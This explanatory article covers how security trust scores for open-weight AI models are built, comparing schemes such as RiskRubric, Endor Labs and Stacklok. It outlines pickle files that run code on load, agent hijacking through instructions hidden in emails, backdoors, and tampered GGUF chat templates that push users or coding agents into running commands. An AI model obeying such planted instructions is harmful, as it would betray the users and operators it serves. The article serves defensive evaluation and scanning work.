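# How security trust scores for open-weight AI models are built and tested

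## What a security trust score is meant to tell a user

A security trust score is a published number, grade or label that sums up the evidence on how risky an AI model is to use. Such scores exist mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Security companies and industry alliances publish them for people who must choose among many models made by strangers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that grades models from A to F, phrases the user's question as "Can I trust this model for my data and my customers?" HighFlame invites teams to use its *OSS Model Supply Chain Security Leaderboard* to "decide which models to trust in production".

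Security trust scores for models take their form from ratings of open-source software packages. In SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*, George Apostolopoulos of the security firm Endor Labs described its model scores as an extension of its work on packages, with separate marks for security, activity, popularity and quality. The analogy is imperfect, partly because a package can pull in dozens of other packages, whereas a model usually descends from one earlier model and may inherit its faults. Apostolopoulos also thought the main danger was deliberately malicious models, more than accidental bugs. This matters for scoring because a project's activity is fairly good evidence that someone will fix a bug but much weaker evidence that nobody planted one.

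A developer who wants to sort customer reviews by tone might find lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads and a security flag warning that its file may run arbitrary code when a program loads it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports 594 references to this model across 449 public code projects, so many people have used it despite the flag. Whether the developer should use it too depends on what the flag means, which is easier to see after following a model from its publisher to where it runs.

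### From the publisher to the running model

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. The publisher uploads them to a hub, a site that stores and distributes models, usually along with configuration files and a descriptive page called a model card. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, holds more than three million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Each model has a repository, a folder that keeps the history of its files. Every change produces a new revision, an exact version of the files identified by a hash (a string of characters computed from the content). A download fetches the latest version on the main branch unless the developer specifies another, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*.

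The format of a weights file matters because loading some formats can run an attacker's code. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, saves weights by default as a pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored object, and those instructions can import and call functions. An attacker can therefore write a file that imports `exec`, the Python function that runs text as code, and passes it any program. The victim may notice nothing, because the file can still deliver the expected content. The demonstration in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* prints a taunt and then returns the harmless message that the recipient was waiting for.

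Hugging Face created a second format, safetensors, to remove this danger. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, a safetensors file consists of a header describing the blocks of numbers, followed by the raw numbers, so it has no place for an instruction. But safetensors protects only the weights file, and a repository may also contain Python code that defines an unusual model design. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) treats this setting as an acknowledgement that the risk remains.

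Before downloading, the developer can look at the warnings beside each file, which come from scanners, programs that inspect model files for malicious or risky content. In October 2025, the malware-analysis service VirusTotal added its results to those Hugging Face already displayed (VirusTotal, 2025).

The developer may also skip the download and send requests to an endpoint, a service that runs the model for its users. According to Hugging Face's *About Inference Endpoints*, an endpoint combines the weights with an inference engine, the software that loads and runs them. Hostile code in the weights file would then run on the endpoint operator's machines instead of the developer's, but an attacker who controls those machines could read whatever customers send to them.

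### Four questions behind one grade

A grade beside a model's name may be an answer to any of these questions, or a blend of several:

- Loading: will opening the files run hostile code?
- Origin: are the publisher and the files what they claim to be?
- Behaviour: will the model misbehave under attack, or on a hidden trigger?
- Copy: is the copy in use the copy that somebody scored?

Scanner labels mostly concern whether a file is safe to load. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so a single alarm marks a file "Unsafe". A "Safe" label is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded two working exploits in a format that none of the scanners supported, and the hub labelled both "Safe". People do rely on such labels. In the same team's survey, 39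 of 53 practitioners with experience of shared models said they would be more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising.

Origin means provenance, the evidence of who made a model, what they made it from, and whether its files have changed since. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter posed as an OpenAI release and copied the genuine model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it became the hub's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two automatic-looking patterns. The instructions told users to run a script, which on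 Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Inspecting only the weights would have missed the attack because it began in the script. Even a model of genuine origin may be unsafe to load. A publisher can sign an upload cryptographically, but Hugging Face states that the signature guarantees only where a file came from, not that it is safe.

A file that contains only numbers can still hold a harmful model, because behaviour is a property of the weights themselves. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Some of these prompts are jailbreaks, which are designed to get past the model's refusals. Others are designed to hijack an agent, a model that can use tools such as email, through instructions hidden in the material it reads. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2025 that agents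 built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow such instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login credentials. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only on a chosen trigger, is harder to find because ordinary test prompts may never set it off. The publisher's name is little help in judging these risks, and F5, a security vendor, warns against using provider or model family as a proxy for attack resistance.

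A score describes the copy of a model that somebody tested on a certain day, which may not be the copy a user runs. The publisher may have uploaded a new revision since then, and a default download will fetch it. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 18 services that run models on request, and by default the system sends each request to the fastest one available, so a developer who keeps the default may not know whose copy is running. A test report can at least identify the copy tested. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), specifies that the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, on their own servers. It warns that tests through commercial endpoints may give different results, especially on security.

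GLM-5.2 also shows that a model can do well on one security question and badly on another, so an average of its results would hide the facts a user needs. Its origin is undisputed, as it is a real release by Z.ai, a Chinese developer listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its behaviour was mixed. The model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working exploit, but none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against it succeeded.

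### Why the same model carries different risks

Risk, in the usual definition, is the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it would do. Both factors depend on what the user does with the model. Suppose that a planted instruction hijacks a certain model one time in ten, and that two companies adopt it. One uses it to summarise notes written by its own staff. The other lets it answer customers' email, with access to their accounts. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

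| | Summaries of staff notes | Agent answering customer email |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages per year | 1 | 50 |
| Chance that each one succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $100 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 | $100,000 |

The expected harm differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two columns, yet the only row that a test of the model could supply is the same in both. A score for the model alone leaves out who can reach it with hostile input, what it can access, and how much harm a failure would do. The user may also care about harm to other people. GLM-5.2's readiness to build exploits matters little to a developer who uses it to sort reviews, but it matters a great deal to the owners of the software under attack. Its refusals give those owners limited protection, because a person who runs the weights can remove the refusals.

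The same holds for hostile code in a file. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a flagged model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. Of the 16,977 flagged models they traced on Hugging Face, 3,757 (22.1 percent) appeared in at least one public code project. That figure is a rough guide to exposure, because a mention in code does not prove that anyone ran the model, and a search of public projects misses private use. None of the recurring coding patterns the researchers extracted from projects where the models appeared included a step to verify the model's provenance or sanitise it.

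For the developer with the sentiment classifier, the flag is a starting point, since the score doesn't change with how the developer loads or uses the model. Loading the file once on an isolated machine with no credentials exposes little. Building it into a product could expose more. The model is already in 82 public web applications on Hugging Face, and five code projects ship it inside production software images. The developer can also lower the risk without changing models, for instance by using PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which accepts little beyond plain numerical data.

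### How to tell whether a score is any good

Precision and recall describe how well a scanner separates malicious models from harmless ones. Suppose a hypothetical hub has 1,000 models, of which 10 are malicious, and a scanner flags 40 models, of which 8 are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious models that the scanner flags, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged models that are malicious, which here is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. A flagged model therefore has a one in five chance of being malicious. For an unflagged model, the chance is 2 in 960, about 0.2 percent, down from 1 percent before the scan.

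Precision also depends on how common malicious models are. If 100 of the 1,000 models were malicious, a scanner with the same error rates would flag 80 of them along with about 29 harmless ones, and precision would rise to 73 percent. Raw counts of warnings are therefore hard to interpret. Digregorio and colleagues cite April 2025 figures showing that Protect AI, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses, had found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or roughly 3.7 percent of repositories. Readers can't tell from these figures how many of the flagged models were malicious, or how many malicious ones the scanner missed.

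Grades also call for measures of reliability and validity. Reliability is whether a score comes out the same when someone repeats the measurement or a second rater does it. If a grading tool runs twice on the same 100 models and gives 95 of them the same letter both times, it is fairly reliable. Validity is whether the score tracks what it is meant to measure. Suppose the tool gives 50 of those models an A and 50 a D, and a later investigation finds two malicious models in each group. Since 4 percent of each group is malicious, the grade is useless as a guide to malice, even if it is reliable. It might still be a valid measure of something else, such as how thoroughly publishers document their models.

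## Which criteria the published scores use

Publishers of trust scores have not agreed on a common list of criteria. Their checks reflect the different kinds of work they did before rating AI models. Endor Labs extended its ratings of software packages to models, so it uses similar criteria for both. HighFlame scans model files. RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's A to F scheme, relies mainly on sending prompts to a running model. Stacklok, a software security company, tests whether a model gives sound advice about insecure code. Two of these schemes can therefore rate the same model differently without either being wrong.

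### Scoring a model from its repository

Endor Labs' *AI model scores* lists 22 factors in four groups. The popularity group counts downloads, likes, linked academic papers, a linked GitHub repository, and the number of Spaces (small web applications on Hugging Face) that use the model. The activity group counts discussion posts and pull requests (proposed changes to the files). The operational group, the largest with 11 factors, covers the provider's reputation, the model's age, access restrictions, the licence, and whether the publisher has disclosed details such as the training data, base model and evaluation results. The security group has only four factors: the use of safetensors, the presence of riskier files such as pickles and Python code, signs of typosquatting (a name that people could mistake for a popular model's), and the presence of example code.

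Nearly all of this information is on a model's page or in its list of files, so a scorer can collect it without running the model, which is practical for a hub with millions of models. Even lxyuan/distilbert-student, the flagged sentiment classifier, could gain points for its many downloads and lose some for its risky file. But none of the factors involves testing how a model behaves. The closest one rewards publishers for reporting evaluation results, which Endor Labs treats as evidence of performance, not security.

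A few of the factors can count both for and against a model. Restricted access lowers the score for accessibility but may raise it for security. Example code lowers the score because snippets can introduce problems, yet clear documentation adds points in the same group, and a model's documentation usually includes an example of how to load it. An older model may score higher if its publisher maintains it and lower if it is out of date. None of these choices is unreasonable, but a user who sees only the composite score can't tell whether a given factor raised or lowered it.

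### Scoring a model from its files

HighFlame's leaderboard covers open-source language models for various business domains. It uses Palisade, the company's own scanner, which has more than 15 validators. Some check whether loading a file could run code, for example through a malicious pickle file or a buffer overflow, in which malformed data exceeds the memory a program has set aside for it. Another checks for tampering with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. Palisade also validates safetensors files and files in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers.

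Palisade covers a model's origin with a cryptographic signature on its files and an attestation under SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built and from what. For backdoors, it analyses the weights statistically for anomalies and drift from a baseline. This check can examine a model without knowing the backdoor's trigger, but legitimate fine-tuning (further training on new data) also moves the weights away from the original.

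Some of the features listed for the Palisade scanner have little to do with ranking models, such as allowing, denying or quarantining a model according to a company's policy. Palisade's behavioural analysis monitors a model in use for prompt injection and manipulated tool calls. For a leaderboard, somebody would have to choose the inputs that real users and documents supply in a customer's system. HighFlame names behavioural risk as one of the leaderboard's signals, alongside file safety and indicators of tampering, but the leaderboard's explanation of its scoring describes a count of findings by severity, with no set of test prompts or attack success rate.

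The leaderboard gives each model a risk level, from Safe to Critical, and a points total. Zero points means the scanner found no problems, and higher totals are worse. On RiskRubric's scale, 100 is the best score, so anyone comparing the two has to reverse one of the scales.

### Scoring a model from its answers

The Cloud Security Alliance leads RiskRubric together with Noma Security, an AI security company whose tools automate the tests. According to Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025), two other companies, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security, also contributed. At launch, the scheme covered more than 40 models, with monthly updates. Forty is about one model for every 75,000 on Hugging Face, and some of the graded models are closed and not on the hub. Use is concentrated in a small number of popular models, so this ratio understates the coverage. Still, someone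 considering an obscure model, where an outside warning would be most useful, is unlikely to find a grade for it.

RiskRubric has six pillars, each with its own rating. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, explains what they cover:

- Transparency: published data sources, disclosures about training, and licence terms.
- Reliability: how much the model's output varies when testers repeat a task.
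- Security: resistance to prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to execute hostile code.
- Privacy: whether the model asks for personal data or leaks its training data.
- Safety: how well its filters for harmful content withstand adversarial prompts.
- Reputation: the model's history and its improvement over time.

Reliability here means how consistent the model's answers are, not how consistent its grade is. It accounts for most of the testing, with more than 1,000 prompts compared with more than 200 adversarial ones. Consistency is valuable in a product, but it is a poor guide to security because a model that obeys a planted instruction every time is perfectly consistent.

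Hugging Face adds that each model undergoes an automated scan of its code components, and that open and closed models face exactly the same standards. These statements are hard to reconcile because the developer of a closed model does not release its files, so an outside tester cannot scan them as it would an open model's. The claim of equal standards is more plausible for prompts, since a tester can send the same ones to any model it can access.

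The results up to September 2025 ranged from 47 to 94 points, with a median of 81, and 54 percent of the models earned an A or a B. Safety scores varied more than those for any other pillar. Models with strong defences against prompt injection almost always did well on safety, which led Hugging Face to suggest that safety is a by-product of good security. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that the tests for both pillars use adversarial prompts, and a model that has learned to refuse suspicious requests will tend to do well on each. The two ratings may therefore partly measure the same thing.

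Transparency also has two meanings. Sima describes the pillar as what the publisher discloses about data, training and licensing. Hugging Face warns that strict guardrails can make a model less transparent, and gives the example of a refusal without an explanation. A publisher could fully document its training data and still release a model that refuses without explaining why, so a user who filters models by transparency needs to know which meaning the rating reflects.

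Each report card lists the vulnerabilities found in testing, with recommended mitigations. This detail is more useful than the letter grade because a company can check specific weaknesses against its own plans.

Other vendors also score models by attacking them. Lakera's *AI Model Risk Index* simulates attackers who address the model directly and attackers who hide instructions in documents it retrieves or in the tools it uses. Lakera developed the index because it considers benchmarks that give every model the same fixed prompts a poor imitation of real attacks. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* treats risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Its benchmark measures how likely an attack is to succeed in each scenario, and Snyk assigns the scenario a potential impact. The score therefore accounts for harm, which an attack success rate alone omits. But the impact figure is specific to Snyk's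 scenario, so a company whose agent can reach more valuable systems would have to substitute its own.

### Scoring a model's knowledge of security

*Announcing the LLM Security Leaderboard*, by Stein-Kousathana, describes the four metrics in Stacklok's leaderboard. A model gets 100 percent on one of them if its weights are stored in safetensors. The other three test security knowledge. In one test, Stacklok gives the model 156 requests to install malicious or deprecated packages and counts how many the model identifies as a problem. The packages come from npm and PyPI, the main public collections for JavaScript and Python. In another, the model has to describe 80 entries from the CVE list, the public register of known software flaws. In the last, it has to find the flaws in 595 snippets of vulnerable code from CyberSecEval, a benchmark by Meta.

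The package test covers a real risk. A developer who asks a coding assistant to install a malicious package would benefit from a warning, and a model that complies helps the attacker. The CVE test is harder to justify as a measure of security, because a model that recites the details of an old flaw may still write code with a new one, and a model that can look up flaws does not need to remember them.

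Stacklok's scoring of the CVE answers can also give a wrong answer a high score. It uses ROUGE on single words, which counts how many words an answer shares with a reference text. In an invented example, the official record is "The parser allows remote attackers to run code" and a model answers "The parser never allows remote attackers to run code". All eight words of the record appear in the answer, so the overlap is almost perfect although the answer says the opposite. For the code snippets, Stacklok uses cosine similarity, which turns two texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. This can recognise a paraphrase, but it still measures resemblance to the right answer instead of checking whether the answer is right.

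Stacklok accepts community submissions, but its tests only make sense for models that generate text. The sentiment classifier just labels tone, so it can't describe a flaw or refuse to install a package. File format is the only one of the four metrics that could apply to it.

### How the criteria match the user's questions

The table below groups the four schemes' criteria by the questions a user may have about loading, origin, behaviour and the copy in use. An entry means the scheme has a criterion on the subject, but that criterion may not settle the question.

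| Scheme | Loading | Origin | Behaviour | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | Safetensors, risky file types, example code | Provider's reputation, lookalike names, disclosed base model | None | None |
| HighFlame | Hostile pickles, buffer overflows, format checks | Signatures and build records | Prompt injection, tool-call manipulation, anomalies in the weights | Signatures |
| RiskRubric (2025) | Scan of code components | Publisher's disclosures, model's history | Reliability, adversarial, privacy and safety tests | Monthly refresh |
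| Stacklok | Safetensors | None | Knowledge of bad packages, known flaws and vulnerable code | None |

All four schemes cover loading, though Stacklok checks only the file format. The same format can earn a model full marks on one metric at Stacklok and be one of 22 factors at Endor Labs. The entries under behaviour have even less in common. RiskRubric's testers try to make a model misbehave, while Stacklok's questions are more like a software security exam, so a model could do well on either and badly on the other.

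The criteria are weakest for the copy of the model that a user actually runs. If a grade is refreshed monthly, a publisher can change the files and the grade may not reflect it for up to a month. A signature is a better safeguard, but only if the publisher signed the model and the user checks the signature on the copy they download. HighFlame itself warns that a model's security may change as people update or redistribute it.

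### RiskRubric's move from models to agents

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced a second version of RiskRubric, with a new platform due in the third quarter of the year. The *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) extends the scheme from models to AI agents and MCP servers. An MCP server gives a model tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Catteddu (2026) argues in *RiskRubric Updates* that companies now deploy models together with these components, so a grade for the model alone misses much of what an attacker could reach.

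The three kinds of service need different tests. For a model, the scanners will test how it responds to adversarial and harmless prompts. For an MCP server, the tests will include its resistance to tool abuse, its supply-chain risk, and how it handles trust passed between components. An agent will have to carry out whole tasks. Because an agent is tested with its tools and memory, this partly answers the objection that a model's score ignores what the model can access. But a company that builds its own agent to answer customers' email would learn little from another agent's grade, even if both used the same model.

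Excessive Agency replaces Reputation, and the other five pillars stay. The new pillar covers whether a service keeps within its scope and boundaries. For instance, an agent with permission to read a calendar should not start sending invitations. Catteddu explains that Reputation had mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. That is a fair criticism, and it applies to other schemes that reward a well-known publisher. But removing Reputation has a drawback, because it was the criterion closest to the question of origin, and the pillars now address origin mostly through the publisher's own disclosures.

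Reputation had counted for only 5 percent of the grade and Excessive Agency will count for 16, so the change shifts the grade further towards behaviour. The new pillar is somewhat artificial for a bare model, because a set of weights has no permissions to exceed until someone connects it to tools, and the result will depend on which tools the tester chooses. Catteddu says the scoring will take account of the type of service, which may reduce this problem.

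Version 1 had a single evaluation engine. Version 2 will accept scores from several organisations, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and will add a confidence index that depends on how many of them have scored the service. The Alliance will keep control of the method.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA list of risks

Microsoft and NVIDIA took a different approach in their joint October 2026 paper, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) presents it as a shared taxonomy with evaluations and controls. The taxonomy has five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias), which are divided into 30 narrower types of risk.

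The paper observes that a company running an open-weight model may have to supply protections that a closed model's provider would otherwise run. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that Microsoft and NVIDIA think the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not on open weights alone. This position conflicts with giving a model one grade for all users, since two companies could assess the same 30 risks for the same model and rightly reach different conclusions.

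The paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file it received is the one the developer published, and only then test what the model does. This check is needed because somebody may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model before it reached the user. The paper says such changes can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so the user may not notice. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

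That last instruction improves on how composite scores usually treat missing evidence. A composite score must still produce a number, so a model without a signature may simply lose a few points, which good results elsewhere then make up. But an entry in a list of open risks stays there until someone deals with it. This gives the user more to read and decide, which is the work a trust score is supposed to save.

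### Model Risk Bench and its separate results

Model Risk Bench is the set of tests that goes with this taxonomy. NVIDIA presented it as new on 1 December 2026 and described it as a framework to assess and address model risk, with contributions from Microsoft and other partners. But Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) dates its release to October, alongside the joint paper. Scale AI, one of the partners, sells data and training services for AI models. It found that some risks in the taxonomy had no public test and built new tests for them.

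The suite covers more than measurement. *助力AI管控* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a sequence in which a company chooses a model, assesses its risks, changes it through post-training (additional training of a finished model) and assesses it again. Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, content safety, detecting tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is developing monitors with NVIDIA that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent.

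Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports tests of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on four of the risks, with a separate result for each and no overall grade. Every test pairs requests that the model should decline with similar ones that it should carry out, so a model can't get a perfect result by refusing everything.

For deliberate misuse, Scale AI used FORTRESS, its benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless lookalikes. Lower scores are better on both halves. Before post-training, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had a risk score of 25.8 when it reasoned before answering. An initial stage of training reduced this to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages reduced it to 15.3, but the score for refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0 to 12.5. Because the two scores are separate rather than combined into an overall grade, users can decide for themselves whether that trade-off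 is worthwhile. A defence agency with no other filter might accept the extra refusals, while a company that answers routine questions might prefer the earlier version.

Whether the model runs with reasoning on or off matters at least as much as post-training. With reasoning off, the same model scored 56.4 before post-training and 38.1 after it. Even after post-training, the model with reasoning off was riskier on this test than it had been before post-training with reasoning on. A published score that omits this setting could mislead someone even if they run the same model files that were tested.

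To test for profiling, or sorting people by traits such as religion or national origin, Scale AI wrote 260 requests and a lawful version of each. The lawful version might ask a model to rank job candidates by interview score, while the profiling version also asks which of them are probably foreign-born. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 8 percent of the profiling requests before post-training and 59 percent afterwards, while completing 99.8 percent of the lawful versions. The trained model still went along with about two in five of the profiling requests.

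The other two tests are less like a typical jailbreak. In one, an attacker hides instructions in an email or support ticket to make the model generate a lot of useless text, which costs its operator money. Bolt ignored 47 percent of these instructions before post-training and 93 percent after. In the other, Scale AI tested whether a model points out that a fact is missing instead of guessing. Lightning did so 86 percent of the time with reasoning on and 37 percent with it off.

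Scale AI does not combine these percentages into an overall score or propose weights for doing so, and there is no natural way to weigh a refused profiling request against a wasted page of text. As used here, Model Risk Bench is a collection of tests, and a company can choose the ones that fit its plans. Someone could build a trust score from these tests, but they would first have to decide how much each risk matters and to whom.

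### Criteria that measure something other than security

Several criteria in these schemes would be useful for choosing a model even if there were no attackers. Licensing is the clearest example. Endor Labs rewards clear and permissive licences, and RiskRubric includes licence terms under transparency. A bad licence can expose a company to a lawsuit, but it doesn't affect whether a file contains hostile code. If two publishers uploaded identical files, one with a permissive licence and thousands of likes and the other with a restrictive licence and no likes, the first should score higher on Endor Labs' criteria, even though both would do the same thing when loaded and run.

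Likes and downloads are more plausible as indirect evidence. An open-source software project with many users has more people who may read the code and report a fault. This argument is weaker for models because nobody can read a backdoor in the weights the way a programmer can read a suspicious function. Users might notice a program that steals passwords on loading, but attackers can fake popularity, as they almost certainly did for the false OpenAI release of May 2026. Under Endor Labs' criteria, that release's likes and copied documentation would have counted in its favour. Only the check for lookalike names might have counted against it.

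Stacklok's tests measure a skill that is useful for security work, not whether the model itself is secure. The two can conflict, because a model that understands software flaws well may give better warnings to a careful developer and also better help to someone building an exploit. GLM-5.2, for example, readily builds exploits, and none of Stacklok's four metrics would detect that.

The Microsoft and NVIDIA taxonomy openly covers more than security. It includes profiling job applicants, which is a discrimination risk, and guessing at a missing fact, which is an accuracy risk. Both are reasonable to include in a list of business risks, and either may harm a company more than a hijacked agent would. Endor Labs' broader criteria are also reasonable, because its score is meant for choosing models in general and has a separate group for security. But the composite score can mislead users who treat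 it as a measure of security alone, since it may rise only because a model has a clearer licence or a busier discussion page.

### What the scorers sell

Most of the organisations that publish these scores also sell something to the people who read them. Endor Labs sells tools for checking the software that companies build on, and its model scores are part of its product documentation. HighFlame's leaderboard showcases Palisade, which companies can use to block models in their development process. Noma Security supplied the tests for RiskRubric and sells protection for AI systems. Lakera and Snyk are also security vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but the first outside scanners for RiskRubric v2 come from a consulting firm and two companies that sell AI security products.

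A company's commercial interests can influence which problems its score emphasizes. A company that sells file scanning has reason to emphasize loading risks, and one that sells prompt filters has reason to emphasize jailbreaks. The criteria in the table follow these specialities fairly closely. A commercial interest does not make a score wrong, though, and security companies have the tools and staff to do the testing.

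Model Risk Bench involves a different conflict of interest, because NVIDIA publishes both models and the tests for them. Scale AI reports that, on its own benchmark, two Nemotron models gave fewer harmful responses than comparable models from the Chinese competitors DeepSeek and Z.ai. The later improvement came from Scale AI's training data and paid training service, so Scale AI supplied the test, the remedy and the evidence that the remedy worked. The detailed figures, including the rise in unnecessary refusals, make the account more credible than a grade alone would, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

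RiskRubric v2 will require scanner operators to disclose when they score their own products or those of an affiliate. The rule does not cover a company that scores an unaffiliated developer's model and then sells fixes for the problems it finds. For outsiders, the practical protection is access to the evidence behind a score. When RiskRubric began, anyone could browse the core ratings for free, but Sima promised the full test data to enterprise users.

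## Scanning model files for code that runs on loading

Much of the evidence on whether a model is safe to load comes from scanners, so a score that uses their findings cannot be more accurate than the scanners.

### How loading a pickle runs code

A pickle consists of short instructions called opcodes, some followed by data. When a program loads a PyTorch model, PyTorch first finds the pickle inside the model file, which is usually an archive with several parts. Python then runs the opcodes in order and keeps the objects it is building on a stack, with the newest on top. The last opcode, STOP, returns the top item to the program.

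Most opcodes do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, single out those that import something from a Python library, call an imported function, or alter an existing object. A simple attack needs only an import and a call:

1. An import opcode fetches a function such as `system`, which runs operating-system commands, and puts it on the stack.
2. Other opcodes put the text of a command on the stack.
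3. An opcode named REDUCE takes both items off the stack, calls the function with the command, and puts the result back.
4. The remaining opcodes can build an ordinary model, which STOP returns.

The command runs in step 3, before the program has a model to inspect. It has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, so it can read the same documents and use the same network connection.

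Harmless models use these opcodes too. A typical PyTorch pickle imports a function that rebuilds blocks of numbers, then calls it with REDUCE. YOLO11, a popular model for detecting objects in images, uses `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, to find the method that runs its detection module. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous. A scanner therefore has to distinguish calls that rebuild a model from calls that do something else.

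Many publishers still use pickle, so the problem persists. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 percent) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### Four ways to judge a file

The simplest method is a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, works mainly this way. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes ModelScan and the similar PickleScan as tools that check for dangerous imports. Checking against a denylist is fast, and the scanner can report which function caused the alarm. But Python and its machine-learning libraries contain a huge number of functions, and a denylist catches only those somebody thought to include. Adding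 more functions causes more false alarms, because some, like `getattr`, have ordinary uses.

An allowlist instead accepts only approved functions. PyTorch's restricted loading mode uses one, as does Fickling, a scanner made by the security firm Trail of Bits. This approach blocks unfamiliar attacks by default, but it also blocks harmless models that use functions not on the list. PickleBall, a research tool, tries to reduce this problem by deriving a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library from that library's source code. In its own evaluation, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also blocked 51 of 252 harmless ones, including 36 YOLO models.

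PickleScan combines both kinds of list. Some imports appear on neither, so the user has to decide whether to treat an unknown import as an alarm. That decision has a large effect on the tool's measured accuracy.

A finding from a list-based scanner is usually short. A sample report in Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit* lists two critical findings and a warning from a 0.29-second scan. One critical finding was that REDUCE calls `posix.system`, which is outside the allowlist. This is strong evidence, since a model has no obvious reason to run a system command while loading. A report that a file imports `getattr` is much weaker evidence, but it can look just as alarming to someone who doesn't know Python.

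Analysis in context looks at how a file uses a function. JFrog, a software security company, built its scanner to reduce false alarms this way. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the scanner parses any code it finds in a model file and checks it for malicious use.

DITTO, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, lets the framework find the pickle as it normally would, then imitates the loading process without executing any sensitive call. It records what the file would import, which arguments it would pass and what it would do with the result. DITTO then discards the routine steps, which reduces the average record from 2,995 entries to 404, and a large language model assesses whether the remaining calls are consistent with rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, the record showed `eval`, a function that runs text as code, receiving a string written by the attacker.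 In YOLO11, it showed `getattr` fetching part of a detection module, and DITTO classified the file as benign.

The last method is to run the model and watch what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, a tool that loads a model in a separate process and gives it a made-up input, such as a random image. ModelShield records the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It links each call to the model operation that caused it, because the framework also makes thousands of harmless calls. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a private key and then sends data to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the key.

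This method checks a model's effects, so it does not need a complete list of dangerous functions. But it can detect only what the model does during the test. ModelShield, for example, runs on Linux, so it will miss a payload that works only on Windows. It also takes longer, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and less than 0.1 for PickleScan. Ali and Case estimate that one copy of ModelShield can process 4,856 models a day. At that rate, scanning three million models would take about 20 months, although a hub could run many copies at once.

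### What safetensors removes and what remains

A safetensors file has no opcodes, so the four steps of the pickle attack have no equivalent. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the safetensors loader also rejects a file unless the blocks of numbers declared in the header fill it exactly. The GGUF format has no such rule, and attackers have hidden a Windows program inside GGUF files.

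The hidden program does not start by itself, because software that runs GGUF models ignores the extra data. The attackers relied on the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. They changed the template so that the model would begin its answers with a command, which a user might copy and run. Other attackers used a template to secretly add instructions for a coding agent to download and run a script. Safetensors does not prevent this, since models in that format also come with chat templates, usually in a separate file.

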